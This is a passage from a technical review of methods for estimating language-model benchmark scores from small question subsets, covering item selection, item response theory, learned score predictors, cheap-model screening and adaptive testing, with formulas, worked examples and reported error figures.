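A value of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are in the wrong order. Predictions can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, if every prediction is 5 points too high, the mean absolute error is 5 points but $\tau$ is 1.

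### Grouping questions by their results

Vivek and colleagues' method, also called Anchor Points, uses each model's confidence in the correct answer, which gives more detail than a 1 for right or a 0 for wrong. It computes the correlation between every pair of questions across the source models. It then searches for a fixed number of questions, the anchor points, so that the other questions correlate as strongly as possible with their nearest anchors. A new model's score is its average confidence in the correct answers to the anchor questions, with each anchor weighted by the number of questions in its group.

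Vivek and colleagues designed this score to rank models rather than to estimate their accuracy. With 1 to 30 questions, it ranked models better than random samples or sets chosen by the similarity of the questions' text. The anchors can also show where a model is weak. In one test, Vivek and colleagues used 30 anchors and the results of 60 source models to predict how the model Falcon-7B would classify the other 842 items in a set. The predictions matched its actual classifications 92% of the time.

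A model's confidence is often unavailable, and it has no obvious meaning for a long written answer. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (*tinyBenchmarks*, 2024) therefore adapted the method to group questions by which source models answered them correctly, as in the invented example. They warn that these groups can reflect coincidences, and that a model specialised in one field may not follow the source models' patterns.

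Fixed weights can also produce large errors. In *SparseEval*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of anchors from 80 to 100 raised the mean absolute error from 2.0 to 7.9 points on MMLU and from 2.3 to 10.6 points on a set of science questions, although more questions should normally help. They attribute the increase to the weights, which depend only on group sizes and never adjust to the prediction errors. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the selection with different source models, Anchor Points chose noticeably different questions, and its predictions on the same science benchmark fell into two separate bands.

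### Modelling ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, describes the chance of a right answer in terms of the model's ability and the question's properties. Maia Polo and colleagues use the formula

$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_i^{T}\theta_l+\beta_i\right)}$$

where $p_{il}$ is the probability that model $l$ answers question $i$ correctly. The other symbols are:

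- $\theta_l$, a short list of the model's abilities.
- $\alpha_i$, which sets how strongly the question depends on each ability.
- $\beta_i$, the question's difficulty. The higher it is, the less likely a model with abilities of 0 is to answer correctly.

Suppose there is only one ability. For a question with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance of success and a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance. For a question with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the chances are 44% and 56%. A model of ability 0.5 has a 50% chance on both questions, but the first question separates weaker models from stronger ones much better.

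The tinyBenchmarks method has four steps:

1. Find the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ that best explain the response matrix.
2. Group questions with similar $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and choose one from each group.
3. Run the new model on the chosen questions, and find the abilities that best explain its results.
4. Use the formula to predict its chance of success on every other question, then average these chances with the results it actually achieved.

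With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, more than 99% of that average is prediction. An IRT formula that fits poorly would therefore give a poor estimate. To limit this risk, the final version, called gp-IRT, mixes the average with the group-weighted score:

$$\hat y = \lambda\,\hat y_{\text{weighted}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_{\text{IRT}}$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ rises with the number of chosen questions and with the estimated error of the IRT predictions, so actual results get more weight when there are many of them or the predictions are unreliable.

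Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset to estimate scores on four benchmarks, with an average error of about 2 points. On MMLU, the average error was 1.9 points for recently released models. For a model with between 50% and 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3 to 4 points on average. But Zhang and colleagues found models for which gp-IRT was off by nearly 10 points on MMLU.

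Metabench, which Kipnis and colleagues presented in 2025, uses IRT to choose questions from several benchmarks together. As Bowyer and colleagues describe the method, it divides the source models' range of ability into bins. For each bin it picks the question with the most Fisher information, which measures how precisely a model's ability can be estimated from its answer. The set therefore includes questions that distinguish between weak models as well as questions that distinguish between strong ones. A flexible curve then converts the results into a full score.

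*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that metabench keeps 3% of the questions from six benchmarks while preserving the overall conclusions. Bowyer and colleagues note that metabench needs many source models to fit the IRT formula well, and that it tended to do poorly with the 15 to 50 they used.

### Learning how to predict the score

The group weights and the IRT formula both depend on assumptions about how questions are related. A tester with enough source models can instead learn which combination of results best predicts the full score.

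#### Swapping questions to reduce the error

SparseEval treats this as sparse optimisation, which means finding a good set of question weights when nearly all of them must be zero. Questions with zero weight do not have to be run.

1. Choose an initial set of questions, either at random or by grouping.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the source models' full scores from their results on those questions.
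3. Record the error $e_m$ for each source model $m$, which is positive if the prediction was too high.
4. Give each unused question $j$ the score $\left|\sum_m S_{mj}\, e_m\right|$, where $S_{mj}$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
5. Add the unused question with the highest score, and drop the chosen question that has the least influence on the error.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, then train a final network.

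Suppose the errors for three source models are 2, −1 and −1. A question that only the first model got right scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A question that only the third model got wrong scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The first question is more useful because its results show exactly which scores the network overestimates.

Zhang and colleagues collected results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and set aside 100 models for testing. The table shows their results averaged over six benchmarks.

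| Method | Error with 20 questions | Error with 100 questions | Kendall's $\tau$ with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 4.2 points | 5.1 points | 0.80 |
| gp-IRT | 5.2 points | 2.1 points | 0.81 |
| Random questions with a trained network | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.90 |
| SparseEval | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.92 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement over gp-IRT comes from the trained network, since even randomly chosen questions gave an error of only 1.3 points. The choice of questions matters more with only 20. Zhang and colleagues describe the errors as below 1%, but with 100 questions that is true for only two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag.

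The network also needs a very large response matrix. Training it on a fifth of the data still kept the error below 1 point on HellaSwag, but that is still nearly 1,000 models, more than most benchmarks have records for.

#### Relevance and redundancy

Bowyer and colleagues use far fewer source models, usually 30. They treat each question as a feature (a measurement used to predict something else) and apply an established method, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR).

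Both parts of the name depend on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another. For two questions $X$ and $Y$ with right-or-wrong results, it is

$$I(X,Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the share of source models with result $x$ on the first question and $y$ on the second. It is zero if the results are unrelated. A question's relevance is the mutual information between its results and the models' full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the questions already chosen.

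In the invented matrix, Q1 and Q2 have identical columns, so they are equally relevant, but Q2 adds no information once Q1 is in the set. The mutual information between Q1 and Q2 is 0.97 bits, compared with 0.02 bits between Q1 and Q5. The method first picks the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.

The second stage predicts the full score using ridge regression, which finds a weight for each chosen question but penalises large weights. Without the penalty, 30 source models would be too few to determine the weights of 50 questions.

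Plain ridge regression assumes that each right answer adds a fixed amount to the prediction. In the invented matrix, no fixed weights for Q1, Q5 and Q7 fit all five models exactly. The fit becomes exact if the rule also subtracts 12.5 points from any model that gets both Q1 and Q5 right, which only model A does. With only five models, the exact fit could easily be a coincidence, so the ridge penalty is still needed.

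Kernel ridge regression takes such combinations into account without listing them. Fifty questions form 1,225 pairs, but the method only has to find one weight $a_m$ for each source model:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\,(x\cdot x_m + 1)^2$$

Here $x$ lists the new model's results on the chosen questions, $x_m$ lists those of source model $m$, and $x\cdot x_m$ is the number of questions that both got right. Squaring this number takes pairs of questions into account.

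With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had lower errors and higher rank correlations than Anchor Points and gp-IRT on benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores. The table shows the results with 10% of the questions, across seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 2.80 points | 0.770 |
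| Anchor Points | 3.77 points | 0.744 |
| gp-IRT | 1.85 points | 0.796 |
| mRMR with ridge regression | 1.79 points | 0.823 |
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.54 points | 0.835 |

The best method put about 8% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11.5% for the random sample. Kernel ridge regression also improved predictions when Anchor Points or gp-IRT had chosen the questions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of the gain comes from the second stage.

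mRMR has an advantage only when there are enough source models to identify the informative questions. With very few, gp-IRT gave lower errors. mRMR also tends to select questions of medium difficulty, because these separate the source models well. A much stronger model might get all of them right, so Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such a set for models much stronger or weaker than the source models.

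Whether a question is of medium difficulty also depends on how a benchmark counts success. A problem that models solve half the time in one attempt is easy when they have 64. On programming problems, Bowyer and colleagues chose questions using the results of single attempts, then predicted how often at least one of up to 64 attempts would succeed. With 10% or 15% of the questions, Anchor Points followed by regression gave the best results.

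### Predicting benchmarks that a model has not taken

Whole benchmarks overlap in the same way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores without using results for individual questions or running the models on those benchmarks.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. The step from 98% to 99% becomes about 17 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, it predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

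$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m - \bar x) + (\bar x_b - \bar x) + u_m\cdot v_b$$

where $\bar x$ is the overall average, $\bar x_m$ the model's average and $\bar x_b$ the benchmark's average. The last term uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark to capture which kinds of task suit the model. Using more than two made the predictions worse.

The main pattern in the completed table is general ability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. A second pattern separates long-document and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search.

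When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 5 points. These predictions are accurate enough to help decide which benchmarks are worth running, but not to compare models with similar scores.

When its prompt named the models and benchmarks, GPT-5.5 did better at the same task, with a median error of 3.5 points. Without the names its error was 4.7 points, so some of its accuracy may have come from memorised published results.

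Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a few benchmarks that would predict all the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. Both figures are optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the same table to choose the benchmarks and to test them, and counted the five benchmarks' own scores as predictions with zero error.

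A stricter test covered 27 models and used only the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The known scores again counted as zero errors, so the figure of 2.57 points understates the typical error. For example, if a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 errors on predicted scores.

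#### Models that answered different questions

Records of individual answers are often just as patchy. Every Eval Ever, a collection of shared results, covers only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs, and 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare models that answered similar questions instead of the same ones. If one model has calculated 17 × 24 and another 18 × 23, their answers still give some idea of how alike the models are.

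An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, represents every question and answer. The similarity of models $i$ and $j$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{q}\sum_{q'} k_Q(q,q')\,k_R\big(r_i(q),\,r_j(q')\big)}{\sum_{q}\sum_{q'} k_Q(q,q')}$$

where $q$ runs over the questions that model $i$ answered, $q'$ over those that model $j$ answered, and $r_i(q)$ is model $i$'s answer to $q$. The function $k_Q$ measures how similar two questions are, and $k_R$ how similar two answers are. Answers to nearly identical questions therefore count most. The method uses these similarities to place the models on an eight-dimensional map and predicts a new model's score from those of its five nearest neighbours.

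Helm and colleagues tested this method on 93 models and 18 tasks from the HELM benchmark, with scores from 0 to 1. When each model answered one question per task, the method's mean absolute error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for using the result on that question as the score. With eight questions per task, using the results directly gave a lower error than the method (0.092 against 0.109), and combining the two estimates reduced it to 0.073.

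The method can also predict how a model will do on tasks it has not attempted. With records from ten models, its error was 0.120, against 0.139 for a method like BenchPress that uses scores alone. With all 93 models, the two methods' errors were almost equal. On 45 models from Every Eval Ever, using the answers still lowered the error from 0.096 to 0.070.

In these tests, Helm and colleagues removed results at random. In practice, whether a result is missing depends on who developed the model, when it came out and how well its developer expected it to do, and this could make predictions harder.

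### What the earlier results cost

Someone has to run the source models before a reduced test set can save any runs. Running 30 source models on 1,000 questions takes 30,000 runs. If the tester then keeps 50 questions, each new model needs 950 fewer runs, so it takes 32 new models to save more runs than the source models used (30,000/950 ≈ 31.6).

More generally, with $M$ source models, $N$ questions and $n$ questions kept, the number of new models needed is

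$$K = \frac{M\,N\,c_s}{(N-n)\,c_t}$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of running a source model on one question and $c_t$ the cost for a new model. If the costs are equal and $n$ is small, $K$ is only slightly larger than the number of source models. A response matrix like SparseEval's, with 5,000 models, would pay for itself on MMLU only after about 5,040 new models if a tester had to build it from nothing.

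If the source models take a tenth as much compute to run as the new models, testing four new models on the set in the first example saves enough compute to make up for building it. But the source models' patterns of right and wrong answers must still match those of the new models. Vivek and colleagues found that patterns from one older family of models did not carry over well to other families, and that a mixture of families worked best.

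Each repeated test during development also counts as a new model. Testing 20 checkpoints with three prompt formats takes 60 tests, or 60,000 runs on the full benchmark. The reduced set takes 3,000 runs, plus 30,000 for the source models, which is 45% fewer in total.

Public results save testers from running earlier models on the full benchmark themselves. The Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM provide results for individual questions, and Bowyer and colleagues used results for 448 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and up to 83 from HELM. But most large public leaderboards publish only total scores, as Helm and colleagues point out. Total scores are enough for BenchPress but not for choosing questions. A new or private benchmark has no earlier results, so its first testers must either run models on the full benchmark or use a method that doesn't need earlier results, such as random sampling.

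## Choosing tests from their content or with a cheaper model

Testers without earlier results can still choose items by reading the questions or by running a cheaper model on them first. Both approaches reduce runs of the model under test. Choosing by content can also reduce labelling if the method needs only the questions.

### Covering the range of questions

Content-based methods describe each item with a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together, and then pick items that represent the whole collection. The numbers can come from an embedding model or from ratings of the skills and reasoning an item requires.

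Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, used embeddings. They joined most questions to their correct answers or tests before computing the embeddings, so their method saves runs but not labels. It looks for the set $A$ of $k$ items with the highest value of

$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

where $V$ is the full collection and $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. This is the facility location formula, which planners also use to place warehouses near customers.

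Suppose questions A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to question D. Choosing A alone gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. Adding B raises the total by only 0.1, while adding D raises it by 0.9, so the method picks D. Always adding the question that raises the total most is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 61,498 items from 35 benchmarks, using the results of 18 models. The table gives the average relative error, so an estimate of 54% for a true score of 50% is an 8% error. The error by capability is calculated separately for tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics, so an overestimate in one can't cancel an underestimate in another.

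| Items chosen | Overall error, random | Overall error, facility location | Error by capability, random | Error by capability, facility location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| 120 | 9.1% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 13.9% |
| 160 | 8.3% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

Part of this lead may come from covering more benchmarks. The overall score was an unweighted average over the benchmarks with at least one chosen item, and the two largest benchmarks held about two fifths of all items. A random sample of 80 from the whole pool would take about 30 items from those two and miss many small benchmarks. Yao and colleagues prevented this in their method by setting the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero. A tester could also prevent it by sampling at random within each benchmark. Facility location still beat random choice without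 the zero-similarity rule, but it may also have reached more of the small benchmarks because it chooses items that cover the pool.

Choosing the most varied items did not work as well. A method that repeatedly adds the item farthest from those already chosen had an overall error of 13.9% with 80 items, worse than random choice, probably because it favours unusual items. Choosing the hardest items gave an error of 69%.

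The method relies partly on earlier results, because Yao and colleagues used the scores of 12 models to decide how many similarities to keep for each item. If the method keeps too many similarities, one item is somewhat similar to nearly all the others, so later picks add almost nothing.

### Scales++

Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, describe items by the abilities they demand.

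1. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of social science. On the scale for attention, "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" rates 0, while finding ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport rates 4.
2. A program drops any scale on which all items have the same rating, compresses the remaining ratings to three numbers per item, and sorts the items into clusters.
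3. The tester runs the new model on the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. The program averages the results, weighting each by the size of its cluster.
5. It also fits a curve for each scale that relates the demand to the model's chance of success. For every item the model has not run on, it averages the predictions of the 16 curves.
6. It combines the cluster estimate with the estimate from the curves, giving the cluster estimate the weight

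$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2+v}$$

where $b$ is the estimated bias of the curves and $v$ the estimated variance of the cluster estimate. If the curves are off by 3 points and the cluster estimate has a standard error of 4 points, $\lambda$ is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36.

Bean and colleagues object to choosing items by earlier models' mistakes because those models' results are expensive to collect and don't exist for new and private benchmarks, and because future models may fail in different ways. Vivek and colleagues found that patterns from one model family carried over poorly to others, which supports the last point. An item's demands stay the same whichever model answers it, but they are useful only if they predict which items a model gets wrong.

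The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard combined. The tests used 95 models, and gp-IRT learned from 300 earlier ones.

| Items chosen, of 28,659 | Random | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ clearly beat random choice only with the smallest sample. With 2% of the items, it did better than random choice on one of the six benchmarks, the same on one and worse on four. Results were better on Humanity's Last Exam. No public record of individual answers was available for this exam, so Bean and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on all of it. With 1% of the questions, Scales++ had an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random choice. With 2%,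 the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points.

Rating an item takes 16 calls to GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues claim an 18-fold saving by comparing this with running 300 earlier models. Compared with the 30 source models that Bowyer and colleagues usually used, the saving would be less than twofold. If every call costs the same, rating the leaderboard's items costs as much as 16 full evaluations, so 17 new models must be tested to recover the cost. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, trains a small network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings and can rate the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. Its errors were 3.6, 2.4, 2.3 and 1.5 points at the four sample sizes.

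*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested facility location and three other content-based methods on six single benchmarks, choosing 20% of the items. These methods often had much higher errors than random choice. The embeddings came from an older, smaller model than the one Yao and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference. But Scales++ also lost its advantage on larger samples and single benchmarks. Content therefore seems most useful for choosing a very small sample from a varied collection.

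### When different questions test the same ability

Ling and colleagues warn in their survey that different-looking items may still test similar abilities. A problem about train tickets and one about mixing paint can require the same division, so running both may add little information. A model can also perform differently on items that look similar. In the juggling problems mentioned earlier, most of one model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7, although the other versions had almost the same wording.

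Choosing whole benchmarks by their content can mislead in the same way. Yao and colleagues ordered their 35 benchmarks by how much new text each one covered. MMLU came first and MMLU-Pro 25th, because MMLU already covered similar questions. But MMLU-Pro is harder, so two models with nearly equal scores on MMLU may differ much more on MMLU-Pro.

Spreading a sample over topics makes an estimate more precise only if the model's success rate differs between topics. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large topics and a model gets half of all questions right. If it gets 50% right on each topic, dividing the sample evenly between them is no better than sampling at random. If it gets 90% right on one and 10% on the other, an even split needs 64% fewer items for the same precision.

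In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little other structure remained. If this is typical, the topics within a benchmark matter much less when choosing tests than the difficulty of its questions, which is hard to judge from their text.

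### The price of screening

A tester can find difficult questions by running a cheaper model on all of them, such as a small model, an earlier version of the model under test or a compressed copy of it. The tester then runs the expensive model only on the questions selected from those results. If the benchmark has answers, the tester can select the questions that the cheaper model got wrong. Otherwise the tester has to use a signal such as the cheaper model's uncertainty, which misses questions that both models get wrong with confidence.

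Suppose there are 10,000 items and the cheap model costs 5% as much per item as the expensive one. Screening everything costs as much as 500 full runs. Running the expensive model on 500 marked items brings the total to 1,000, so the screen pays only if those 500 items tell the tester more than 1,000 random ones would. In general, if the cheap model costs a share $c$ of the full price, there are $N$ items and the tester chooses $n$, each chosen item must be worth more than

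$$1 + \frac{cN}{n}$$

random items. That is 2 in this example. It would be 6 if the tester ran the expensive model on only 100 items, and 1.25 with 2,000.

Suppose also that the expensive model fails on 500 of the 10,000 items and the cheap one on 2,000. The tester picks 500 of those 2,000 at random. The table shows how many of the expensive model's failures this would find.

| Share of the expensive model's failures on which the cheap model also fails | Failures found by screening | Failures found in 1,000 random items |
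|---|---|---|
| 20%, as expected by chance | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 50 |
| 100% | 125 | 50 |

To estimate the overall score, the tester must also sample items that the cheap model got right. If the cheap model shares 80% of the expensive model's failures, the expensive model fails on 20% of the marked items and 1.25% of the others. The best division of 500 runs between the two groups gives a standard error of 0.76 points, compared with 0.69 for 1,000 random items. More than half of the 500 runs go to items that the cheap model got right, so the tester would find only about 51 failures, hardly more than with the random items. To find 100 failures, the tester would have to use all 500 runs on marked items, leaving none to estimate the failure rate on the others. Surrogates in the active-testing studies reduced the number of labels by roughly a quarter to a third, but this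 screen needs to halve the number of runs.

### Do models fail on the same questions?

Most of the evidence on shared errors does not measure the overlap in the table. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size, and for more accurate models. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a cheap model fails where an expensive one does.

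Models can fail on different questions even if they usually choose the same wrong answer when they fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model got 9.5% of the questions wrong, so for more than four fifths of the questions it missed, at least one other model was right. Screening questions with one of those other models could therefore miss many of the best model's failures.

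Forecasting provides more direct evidence that the same questions are hard for different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Ling, Zhong and colleagues attribute such similarities to shared architectures, overlapping training data and training one model on another's outputs.

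A much weaker model is a poor screen even if it fails on every input the expensive model fails on, because if it gets nearly every input wrong, it selects nearly every input for testing. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that a small model's accuracy is a poor guide to a large model's reasoning. It recommends instead measuring the probability the small model assigns to a suitable reference solution.

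### Making the screen cheaper

An earlier version of the model under test has often run on the items already, so testers can use its results without running it again. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses an agent's past runs to estimate the difficulty of each question, divides the questions into equal groups by difficulty, and picks one of medium difficulty from each group. Testers who rerun only the items the old version failed will miss any that it passed but the updated version fails. RiskBlend looks for these regressions.

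A compressed copy probably shares more failures with the original than a separately trained small model does, but it may take too much compute to run. If it needed 30% as much compute as the original, screening 10,000 items would use the equivalent of 3,000 full runs. Testing the 500 chosen items on the original would bring the total to 3,500. The same compute could test 3,500 random items, which would contain about 175 failures at a 5% failure rate, so the 500 chosen items would have to contain more than 175 failures for the screening to be worthwhile.

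BestRand, a method by Ling, Zhong and colleagues, screens only part of the benchmark and uses the selected subset for several models. To choose $k$ items, it draws a random pool of $4k$ and runs five "probe" models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets of $k$ items from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. This helps avoid unusually easy or hard samples.

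With 10% of the items, BestRand had an average error of 2.67 points on 44 text benchmarks, compared with 3.17 for random choice. On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were 4.82 and 5.48. Random choice would need about 13.5% of the items to match BestRand on text, so BestRand saves about $0.35k$ full runs per model tested. If each of its $20k$ probe runs costs 5% as much as a full run, the probes cost the same as $k$ full runs, and the total savings exceed that cost from the third model on.

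Using only the cheapest probes may reduce the benefit, because probes chosen from across the range of scores worked better than low-scoring ones alone. BestRand also barely changed how well the sample ranked the models. On the text benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.922 with BestRand and 0.921 with random choice. An unusually easy sample raises every model's score, so correcting for it makes the scores more accurate but hardly affects their order.

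## Choosing the next test from results so far and deciding when to stop

Most reduced test sets use the same questions for every model, but a question that separates two weak models may be trivial for a strong one. Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Sequential stopping uses the results so far to decide whether to continue the test. Both reduce the number of times the model under test must be run. Adaptive testing, like other methods that rely on results from previously tested models, does not reduce the number of labels needed. A stopping rule can work without results from other models, and it also saves labels if the tester obtains them during the test.

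### The adaptive loop

Adaptive testing comes from education, where a computer gives each candidate harder or easier questions depending on their answers. For a language model it works like this:

1. Fit the IRT formula to the results of source models. This gives each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
2. Start with a rough estimate of the new model's ability, such as the average of the source models.
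3. Find the unused question that carries the most information about a model of that ability.
4. Run the model on it and update the estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

The measure in step 3 is Fisher information. If $P_i(\theta)$ is the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly, the information is

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big).$$

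With a discrimination of 1.5, a question that the model has a 50% chance of passing carries 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units. One that it has a 90% chance of passing carries only 0.20, because a right answer was likely anyway. The information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\hat\theta)}}.$$

A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 units, which takes 20 questions of the first kind or 55 of the second.

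Suppose the source models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. The first question then has a difficulty near 0. If the model gets it right, its most probable ability rises to 0.49, so the next question has a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.13.

If the question bank covers the right range, every model eventually gets questions it answers correctly about half the time, so the percentage of correct answers can't be used to compare models. The tester has to report the ability estimate instead, or convert it into a predicted score.

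### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this loop to follow language models through training. They fitted a separate IRT formula to each of six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 102 source models. They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

They measured two main outcomes. The first was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, measured as the average distance between predicted and true rank. The second was how much the result varied from one checkpoint to the next, calculated as the sum of all the rises and falls divided by the net change over training, so a curve that only rises scores about 1. Lower is better in both halves of the table.

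| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | 100 | 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 10 questions, Fluid Benchmarking gave a training curve about as steady as the one from accuracy on 500 random questions. Most of the improvement in rank distance came from replacing accuracy with an ability estimate, which a tester can do without adaptive selection. By 500 questions, adaptive selection hardly improved rank distance. Its main benefit was a steadier curve, which makes it easier for a developer to see whether the last few days of training improved the model.

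Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per set compared with 0.75 in a set of 100 random MMLU questions. Strong models often "fail" a question with a wrong label, which gives the question low discrimination. The selection formula squares the discrimination, so the method rarely chooses such questions.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses standard error limits of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with at least 30 and at most 500 questions. Reaching the 0.1 limit requires 100 units of information, or at least 178 questions with a discrimination of 1.5.

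### Scores between right and wrong

Summaries and translations usually get a score on a continuous scale. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the loop to scores between 0 and 1. They treat a model's score on a question as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $k\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ rises with ability in the same way as the chance of a right answer and $k$ measures how noisy the scores are. The information they use is then

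$$\tilde I(\theta) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}.$$

With $k = 0.1$, roughly the average in their experiments, a question with an expected score of 0.5 carries 2.5 units and one with an expected score of 0.9 carries 0.9.

Their aim is to rank several models, so they stop when the order is clear. For two neighbours in the ranking whose estimated abilities differ by $d$, the probability that the one ahead is really better is

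$$\Phi\big(d/s\big), \qquad s^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two estimates and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2 and both standard errors are 0.3, the probability is 92%, short of the 97.5% that the method requires. Reducing both standard errors to 0.2 raises it to 98% and settles the pair, but takes 2.25 times as much information. While a pair is unsettled, the method gives the next question to whichever model offers the larger expected gain in precision per dollar, which is often the cheaper one.

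Balkır and colleagues ranked groups of four models on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, covering five datasets. The budget was the cost of about 20 questions per model, or 2% of the full test. Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.75 for their method, compared with 0.62 for random questions and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most informative ones. Four models form six pairs, so their method put an average of about 0.75 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 1.1 for random questions.

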